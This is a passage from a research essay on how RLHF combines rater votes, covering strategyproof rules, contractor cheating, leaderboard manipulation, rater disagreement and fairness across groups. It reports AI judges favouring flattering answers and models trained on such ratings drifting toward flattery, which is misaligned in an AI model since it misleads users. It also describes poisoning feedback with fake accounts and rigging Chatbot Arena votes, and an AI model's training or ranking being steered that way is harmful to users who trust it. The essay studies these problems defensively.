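where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per labeler, and κ is larger when those comparisons cover the possible policies poorly. Four times as many comparisons halve the possible gain.

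If everyone is honest, the loss compared with the best policy is at most about

√(d / k) + κ* · k · √(d / n),

where κ* measures how well the comparisons cover the best policy. More labelers shrink the first term but increase the second. Doubling their number without increasing the second term takes four times as many comparisons from each.

The first term also depends on the median weight approaching the average as more labelers join. This happens if preferences are spread symmetrically, but not in the Pell Grant example, where the median value of the information is −1 and the average is 1.2. Using the median there would hide the information however many users took part. The median prevents exaggeration by ignoring how strongly users feel, which a developer would need to know in this example.

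### Rewarding honest reports

Developers could instead reward people for honesty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes older methods, such as Bayesian truth serum, that set payments so that people earn the most by giving honest opinions, even when nobody can check those opinions immediately.

In *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, Hao and Duan (2026) use influence instead of money to encourage honest reports. Workers see two responses to a question, such as whether a road is congested, and report how likely one of them is to be correct. The platform averages their reports, later learns the truth from road sensors, and gives accurate workers more weight in the next round. Workers who exaggerate to sway one result therefore lose influence over later ones.

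The method provably makes honesty each worker's best strategy, and its regret grows no faster than √T, where T is the number of rounds. Regret is the accumulated loss from not knowing at the start which worker is most accurate. Going from 100 rounds to 10,000 multiplies the bound by 10. With a median, regret can grow 100-fold, because a median never gives the most accurate worker full weight.

The method works only when the truth eventually becomes known. It could help with traffic reports and some factual questions, but not with how formal a chatbot should be or which side of a political argument it should favor, where raters have the strongest reasons to exaggerate.

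### Contractors who cheat

There seems to be no public record of raters misreporting to steer a deployed model toward their own views. The closest documented case involves contractors, several of whom lost their jobs for having AI do their work, as Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*. Some of these training projects involve more than 10,000 contractors, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*. One person who had trained models for several companies admitted either choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst answer.

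That person misreported on purpose, but apparently not to get a particular kind of model. Strategyproof learning wouldn't have helped, since it only removes the incentive to lie for people who care about the result. Such ratings also do limited harm if they are uncommon. If honest raters pick the better response 80% of the time, that response still wins with 77% of the ratings when 10% of them are random, and with 74% when 10% are deliberately reversed.

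Ratings produced by AI could do more harm because chatbots share tastes. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that chatbots acting as judges chose flattering answers much more often than people did. If 10% of ratings come from a chatbot that picks flattery 80% of the time, and people are evenly split, flattery wins 53% of comparisons. With an optimization strength of β = 5, a model that started out flattering users half the time would end up flattering them 65% of the time.

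Quality checks are an obvious but imperfect defense. IBTimes Australia reports that the rules for reviewing contractors' work forbid AI detection tools as unreliable and direct reviewers to look for patterns, such as unusually fast work. HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which summarizes interviews by *New Scientist*, quotes a worker who says that only the most careless get caught. The same worker blames low pay and projects that end without warning. If the worker is right, better contracts might improve the ratings more than a new voting rule would.

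Workers also misreport facts about themselves. Hao and Duan cite evidence that a substantial number of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, give false answers to screening questions to get better-paid work. These workers are misreporting strategically, but to raise their pay rather than to influence the model. Checking their qualifications would address the problem more directly than changing how their votes count.

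### Poisoned feedback and rigged votes

Attackers who poison feedback do care about the result, but they may control many accounts, and strategyproof rules are usually designed for one report per person. If the rater who wants a formality level of 5 opens four extra accounts and reports 5 from each, the median becomes 5, while the mean rises only to 4.1. The first defense is therefore to limit who can vote and how often.

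Robust statistics can limit the remaining damage. Kleine Buening and colleagues explain that research in this field assumes some share of the data is corrupt, whatever the cause. It can lead to the same formula as research on strategic misreporting. A median, for example, resists both exaggeration by genuine account holders and a minority of corrupt reports, so a developer might adopt one without thinking about strategy.

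Fleisig and colleagues used about 100,000 votes on 55 models from Chatbot Arena to estimate how vulnerable public leaderboards are to manipulation. Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena and now Arena, ranks models with a Bradley-Terry fit. In simulations, manipulating the votes, the prompts or the set of competing models could each raise a model by at most 15 to 20 places. Manipulating both the prompts and the set of models raised a model by 45 places. Raising a model by two or three places required manipulating less than 2% of the votes.

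They did not test this on the live site, where the main ranking has over 5 million votes. They found that the number of manipulated votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the total, so 2% there would be about 100,000 votes. They mostly suggest preventing dishonest voting by controlling access, such as by requiring verified logins and blocking bots. They also suggest giving groups of similar prompts equal weight to counter skewed prompts.

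In one case, changing the voting rule reduced the largest gain from adding extra models, from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81. The new rule gave less weight to wins by low-ranked models, much as Nauru's voting system gives less weight to low places on a ballot.

### Companies that game a leaderboard

Companies have a strong motive to influence Chatbot Arena's rankings because customers and investors pay attention to them. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta privately tested 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025. Companies could test several variants and publish only the score of the one they chose.

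Some of the advantage comes from luck, because a company that publishes the best of many noisy scores benefits from the noise. When Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model, the copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena correctly attributed the difference to ordinary noise, since the margins of error overlapped.

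As a rough estimate, the highest score among 27 identical copies would average about 20 points above the true value, since the copies' margins of error were about 20 points, which implies a standard error of about 10. In early 2026 the top model beat the 20th only 58% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of about 56 points. At that spacing, 20 points of luck would move a model up around seven places.

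LMArena says the advantage from testing many variants fades as new votes come in, and estimates it at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues' simulations gave much larger gains, about 50 points for 20 variants in one passage and 100 points for 10 variants in another. LMArena objects that these results depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ. Neither side is neutral, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on it.

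Meta's Llama 4 Maverick appeared in second place on LMArena's leaderboard, but the version tested was an "experimental chat version" and not the one Meta released, according to developer Simon Willison's *Initial impressions of Llama 4* (2025). Willison quotes LMArena as saying that Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the tested version's answers were longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said the results "were fudged a little bit", as quoted in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

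A strategyproof voting rule would not have prevented this, because the voters may have been honest. Many of them probably liked the customized model's answers. Using its score to promote a different model was misleading, and LMArena could prevent that by testing the version people can download. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score and limiting private tests. LMArena instead promised to mark some scores as provisional until enough new votes arrived. Willison objected that its initial response did not address the main problem, which is that companies benefit from cherry-picking when scores are hidden.

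Designing a strategyproof system looks more useful when companies openly submit several copies of a model. In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that submitting copies can help a company even if all voters have the same preferences and report them honestly, because each copy gets its own votes and so has another chance at a lucky score. The earlier problem with near-duplicate responses is different because disagreement among raters can cause it even with unlimited data.

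Their solution requires each company to rank its own models. If the votes contradict that ranking, the models involved all get the lowest of their scores. Suppose Cohere had ranked the copy that scored 1052 above the one that scored 1069. Both would get 1052, the score Cohere would have had with only the higher-ranked copy. If the scores had been reversed, the higher-ranked copy would have kept its 1069, so the lower-ranked copy never raises the company's best score.

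The possible gain from submitting copies shrinks in proportion to 1/√s, where s is the number of votes on each pair of models. This is a success for strategyproof design, but the strategic players are the companies being ranked rather than the voters. The design also doesn't stop a company from testing variants privately and withdrawing the weaker ones, so the site would still need disclosure rules.

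### When models learn from the public

A social choice theorist could reply that documented cases are rare because developers have mostly relied on paid raters, who have little stake in the result. Users may care much more about what a chatbot says about an election or which product it recommends. Developers already use public feedback. OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings in 2025, and Hao and Duan note that ChatGPT and Gemini continuously collect ratings and corrections from users.

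Leaderboard votes can also influence training. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on mixtures with different shares of Chatbot Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena points out that an AI judge grades that test, so the result doesn't show how much the model would gain with human voters.

A small group could have a large effect on a narrow topic. Suppose 1,000 of a million ratings concern one disputed issue, and those ratings are evenly split between two sides. If a group adds 250 ratings for one side, the split becomes 60–40, although the group provided only about 0.025% of all ratings. As in the earlier 60–40 example, strong optimization could then make the other side's answer rare.

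A strategyproof rule would help only if the 250 are real people who exaggerate or lie. If they are fake accounts, the developer needs access control. If they are real people giving their honest opinion, nobody has misreported, and the developer has a sampling problem that weighting might correct.

Quality checks are also harder to run on the public. *Users as Annotators* (2025) says that contracts, performance tests and questions with known answers are not feasible with anonymous users. It proposes showing users answers from two models, one known to be better, and using their choices to decide how much to weight their ratings. This could filter out careless users, but a strategic voter could choose honestly on most topics and lie only on the one that matters to them. A rule that makes lying pointless would work better against that voter than a quality check, provided each person has only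 one account.

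## Whether another voting rule changes the result on real ratings

Arguments for changing how developers combine votes rely mostly on theorems and hypothetical voters, but a few researchers have now compared voting rules on real ratings. Their results depend on why raters disagree and whether the pattern of disagreement makes the rules pick different winners.

### Why raters disagree

Zhang and colleagues studied two datasets of responses to mostly real user requests. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored both responses in about 12,000 pairs for helpfulness, from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a pair as divided if raters preferred different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divided. Raters strongly preferred opposite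 responses in 11% of pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

The researchers then read random samples of divided pairs and recorded the causes. A pair could have several, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
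| Refusals: safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals: model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals: one response complies, one refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals: two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | 14% | 24% |

The clearest conflicts of values are among the refusals. One user asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, and raters had to choose between a response that listed some and one that rejected the idea. Other disagreements come from underspecified tasks. When a user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one response described the server's virtues and the other imitated its command line. Both readings are reasonable, and one more sentence from the user would have made clear which was intended. Disagreements about complexity are similar, because the right technical level depends on who is asking.

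Disagreements about verbosity, format and aesthetic taste fall in between. Verbosity is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. Two people can want answers of different lengths without either misunderstanding the task, but a developer can let each user choose a length, so nobody has to accept the majority's taste. Disagreements about errors need fact-checking, since raters may miss a mistake or disagree about how much it matters.

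Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects personal preference, which contradicts the common practice of treating it as noise. They sampled only 50 to 100 pairs per dataset, and the three researchers who labeled the causes of disagreement agreed only moderately with one another. Even when a split has a plausible reason, the raters might not split the same way again. Ghafouri and colleagues found that some raters contradicted themselves on identical items.

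Zhang and colleagues also trained one reward model on the majority verdict for each pair and another on every individual rating. The earlier theorems show that the first follows the Copeland rule in the ideal case and the second follows Borda count. On MultiPref pairs that most raters had called a tie, the first model gave its preferred response a 66% chance of winning on average, and the second gave it 58%. That difference can grow in training. If a language model starts out giving two responses equally often, then with β = 5 it ends up giving the preferred one 97% of the time when the score gap is equivalent to 66%, and 83% of the time when the gap is equivalent to 58%.

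Keeping every rating did not solve the main problem, which is that reward models score two responses almost as far apart when raters disagree as when they agree. One model, trained on HelpSteer2's combined scores, put the responses 1.57 points apart when raters agreed and 1.34 points apart when they strongly preferred opposite responses. Some gap is reasonable when raters disagree, because a majority may still prefer one response. A reward model that gave each response a range of scores was better at distinguishing pairs that raters disagreed on from pairs they agreed on.

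### How common cycles are

With only two responses, every standard voting rule picks the one the majority prefers, so data on separate pairs is little help in telling whether the choice of rule matters. Rules can pick different winners when people compare three or more responses, especially if the majority preferences form a cycle (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A).

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that with at least three raters, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. They assume that raters draw their rankings from a certain random model. In its simplest version, all rankings are equally likely, and three raters produce a cycle among a given trio of responses one time in 18. Fifty responses contain 19,600 trios, so about 1,090 of them would form cycles on average.

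The theorem covers cycles anywhere in the list, but a cycle among the worst responses hardly matters to a developer. It also has little bearing on raters whose rankings agree more than the random model allows. *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) measured how often real panels produce cycles. Five professional designers ranked four AI-generated designs for each prompt, using criteria such as typography and color harmony. A second group of five did the same with other criteria. Together the groups covered nine criteria, with 80 prompts for each. For comparison, the researchers drew panels of five people and four items at random from older datasets.

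| What people ranked | Panels with a cycle |
|---|---|
| Graphic design, nine criteria | 6.2–15.0% |
| Image quality | 6.0% |
| Sushi | 10.7% |
| Films | 14.6% |
| Random rankings | 21.1% |

Across the nine criteria, cycles occurred in about 84 of 720 cases, compared with about 152 expected from random rankings. No criterion had more cycles than expected by chance, and four had significantly fewer. Zhu and colleagues infer that the designers share a weak common ordering with individual noise, rather than being split into factions.

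The evidence for a shared ordering is good, but low cycle rates can't rule out factions. If three designers rank the images one way and the other two rank them in reverse, the majority follows the three on every pair and no cycle appears. Other results make two opposed camps unlikely. In that example, the correlation between two designers' rankings would average −0.2, but the measured averages ran from 0.10 to 0.22. Each group also had one designer who disagreed with the others unusually often, which looks more like a lone dissenter than a faction. There could still be camps whose tastes differ without being opposite.

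About 88% of the cases had no cycle. Five strict rankings can't produce a pairwise tie, so each of these cases has a Condorcet winner, which Copeland, ranked pairs and maximal lotteries would all choose. Borda count might not, because it can override a majority even when there is no cycle, as it did when it chose red over blue in the five-voter example. Zhu's cycle rates therefore show that these three rules would usually agree with one another, but not how often Borda count, the rule closest to ordinary RLHF, would agree with them.

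Cycles are easier to find when researchers combine criteria instead of people. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treated measures such as accuracy, speed and answer length as voters that rank language models, and found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects in the MMLU benchmark. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) built test sets of 216 to 363 cycles by switching between criteria such as honesty and helpfulness from one comparison to the next. One consistent person could produce all of these cycles by switching criteria in the same way, so they are not evidence that raters disagree.

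The choice of voting rule doesn't always matter when measures are combined, either. *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) ranked four models on a Japanese finance test. Bradley-Terry, Borda count and ranked pairs gave the same ranking once the researchers removed two uninformative measures. With all five measures, the rules ranked the two closest models differently.

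### Experts, crowd workers and tie-breaking

In MultiPref, two ordinary crowd workers and two experts who had passed a screening rated each pair. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) used this split to test how much the choice of raters matters. On 2,885 pairs, the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowd workers, but the two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs. In a second dataset, MT-Bench, the benchmark's authors and outside experts chose opposite winners on 8.5% of comparable items.

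Ordinary noise could produce numbers like these, so the 9.2% figure doesn't show that experts and crowd workers want different things. If every rater, expert or not, independently picked the better response 80% of the time, then in cases where two experts agree with each other and two crowd workers do too, the two pairs would still name opposite winners 11% of the time.

Jha's other comparison comes closer to testing the voting rule. The two experts gave different verdicts on 50.1% of all pairs, so combining their verdicts requires a way to count splits. When Jha counted every split as a tie, experts and crowd workers named opposite winners on 2.5% of the 10,461 pairs. When the rule favored the first response shown in any split, the figure rose to 29.8%. With so few raters per pair, the way splits were counted determined a large share of the labels.

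Hardly any of this affected the resulting ranking of six language models, which was identical for experts and crowd workers under four of the five ways of handling splits. The fifth changed the rank of four models, but Jha attributes this to a quirk of the data, in which the second response won far more often than the first.

The ranking also stayed the same partly by luck. Replacing crowd workers with experts changed a model's win rate by up to 2.8 points, and two neighboring models were only 0.8 points apart, which gave them a 38% chance of trading places. Jha estimates that changes of this size would move at least one model 28% of the time in a ranking of six models, 86% with ten and 99.97% with twenty.

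Reward models train on individual labels, so they can still learn from errors that averages over thousands of pairs hide. Jha expects this but did not train any reward models. Three AI judges in the same study agreed with the crowd workers about 4 to 7 points more often than with the experts, so replacing people with an AI judge could also change whose taste counts.

### Who gains under each rule

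Two rules that usually favor the same response can still distribute the benefits differently. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, using real choices from four datasets. They estimated each person's preferences separately, as a weighted sum of features, and then calculated how much each person would gain from a model that followed a given rule, compared with one that chose at random.

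One rule always picks the option with the highest average benefit. Another, called random dictatorship, lets a randomly chosen person decide each question, so no one gains by lying. Ordinary RLHF at β = 1 works roughly like this if raters are perfectly consistent and each contributes the same share of the ratings for every comparison. The table shows how much of the best possible average benefit random dictatorship loses. The last column shows how often the estimated preferences predicted choices the researchers had held back.

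| Dataset | Benefit lost | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 87.8% |
| Chatbot responses (Community Alignment) | 26.0% | 74.5% |
| Donated food | 31.0% | 79.5% |
| Trolley problems (Moral Machine) | 41.8% | 60.1% |

Part of these losses may come from how often the model picks the option the rule ranks first, rather than from which option that is. Suppose 80% of people prefer one answer, 20% prefer another, and everyone cares equally. Random dictatorship gives the majority's answer 80% of the time. This loses 40% of the average benefit of always giving that answer, although both rules rank the two answers the same way. Ordinary RLHF with β = 5 would give the majority's answer 99.9% of the time and recover nearly all of the loss, at the expense of the other 20%.

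The largest loss also depends on the least accurate predictions. The estimated preferences predicted only 60.1% of the trolley choices correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Errors in estimating each person's preferences can look like disagreement between people, which would exaggerate the loss from letting a random person decide. The estimate for donated food comes from just 19 people.

The results for individuals are better evidence that the rule matters. The highest-average rule, ordinary RLHF and random dictatorship would each leave some of the 2,387 raters of chatbot responses worse off than random answers would. Wojtowicz and colleagues also tested rules that maximize the average benefit while keeping everyone above a minimum. With the same preferences, these rules protected the people who would otherwise have lost most. They also lowered the average benefit, and lowered it further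 as the minimum rose, mostly because a few people's preferences were hard to reconcile with everyone else's.

All of these figures depend on the assumption that 15 features can describe what people like about a chatbot's response. The researchers don't claim that 15 are enough in practice, and they calculated the benefits without training a chatbot for people to try.

### Protecting the worst-off group

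Other experiments do train language models under different rules. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) trained a small Gemma model to predict how people in different countries answer survey questions. The model got a separate reward for each country, and the researchers combined these by taking the average, the lowest or the highest. They also tried an adaptive rule that gives more weight to countries whose scores have been low so far. For example, a country with a running score of 0.7 gets 2.7 times the weight of one with 0.8.

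In one task, the reward depended on the distance between the model's predictions and each country's answers, where 0 is a perfect match. The average, lowest and adaptive rules all produced an average distance of 0.05 and a distance of 0.06 for the worst-off country. Using only the highest reward lowered the average distance to 0.03 but raised the worst-off country's to 0.07.

The rules differed more when the model had to put the answers in order of popularity, with a score from 0 to 1 for correct positions:

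| Rule | Average score | Worst-off country's score |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Lowest | 0.53 | 0.44 |

Training on the lowest reward was meant to protect the worst-off country but left it slightly worse off than averaging did, possibly because this rule ignores all the other countries at each step and so gives the model less to learn from.

*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) repeated the comparison with three small models and added demographic groups within the United States. A revised adaptive rule raised the worst-off group's score by up to 28% compared with averaging. When the models predicted how countries would answer, however, averaging was competitive for the two larger models and fell clearly behind only for the smallest, which had 0.6 billion parameters. When a Llama model ranked answers for the American groups, training on the lowest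 reward gave the worst-off group a score of 0.294, compared with 0.285 under the adaptive rule, but lowered the average score from 0.499 to 0.434.

Predicting survey answers is easier than writing one answer for everyone. A model that predicts a 60–40 split is nearly right for both a country that splits 55–45 and one that splits 65–35, whereas a blog post on the death penalty has to take a position or balance several. The researchers suspect that their survey questions were relatively easy to reconcile across countries. They also used another model's predictions as each group's preferences, because many countries had answered only some of the questions.

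### Few datasets can test a voting rule

A good test needs several responses to the same prompt, several people who judge all of them, and a record of who gave which rating. Public datasets usually lack at least one of these. PRISM has 1,500 participants from 75 countries, and *PEBS* (2026) uses it because it keeps a permanent identifier for each rater. But Jha points out that only one participant rated each conversation, so nobody can compare two people's opinions of the same response. HelpSteer2 originally came with combined scores and no rater identities. Its developers had also removed the pairs with the most disagreement, where a different rule would be most likely to change the result. Zhang and colleagues later released the individual ratings for both of their datasets.

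The graphic-design dataset meets all three requirements but covers only ten designers, whose main working language was English. A small panel can easily miss a minority view. If 5% of people hold a view, a random panel of five will include none of them 77% of the time. Recruitment can also exclude them altogether, and then every rule would look equally good even with a very large panel. For example, if rules agreed on HH-RLHF, we could conclude little about the public, because a few people did much of the rating.

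Researchers could learn more by asking several hundred people from different backgrounds to rank the same five or six responses to each of many prompts, including contested ones. They could count how often majority vote, Borda count and rules that protect a minority choose different responses, then train a separate model on each rule's choices. If the same people ranked some of the responses again a few weeks later, the researchers could estimate how much of the disagreement was noise.
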